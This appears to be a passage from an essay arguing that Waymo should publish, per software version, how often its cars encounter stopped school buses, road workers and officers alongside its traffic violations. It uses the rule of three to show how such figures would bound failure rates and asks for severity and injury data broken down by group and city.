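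The average-harm side can reasonably reply that human drivers break these rules too. On that January morning in Austin, five people drove past the same bus. If Waymo's cars break the rule less often than people do, then insisting on strict compliance from the machines alone could put more children in danger.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether they do, because the published numbers count violations but not the buses the cars met. Nineteen violations would be very bad in 200 encounters and fairly good in 20,000. Waymo could publish, for each version of its software, how many stopped school buses, closed lanes and officers its cars encountered and how often they broke the rule. Data on human drivers could be collected too, since the Austin bus in the January case carried cameras that film every vehicle that fails to stop. By the rule of three, 300 encounters in a row without a violation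 would show a failure rate below 1%, and 30,000 would show one below 1 in 10,000. We can't work out a similar limit from "no citations since March" without knowing the number of encounters.

Figures on how close each breach came to hurting someone would also help, such as the car's speed and its distance from the nearest child or worker. In the present counts, a breach in an empty construction zone at midnight is one violation, the same as a breach with a student in the road. Injury figures by group and by city would help too, because otherwise fewer injuries among passengers in Phoenix could hide more among children in Austin.

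These figures might settle much of the dispute. If the cars broke each rule less often than people do and every group was safer, there would be no trade-off to argue about. If the total fell but schoolchildren or road workers were hit more often, a legislature would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and more data wouldn't help.
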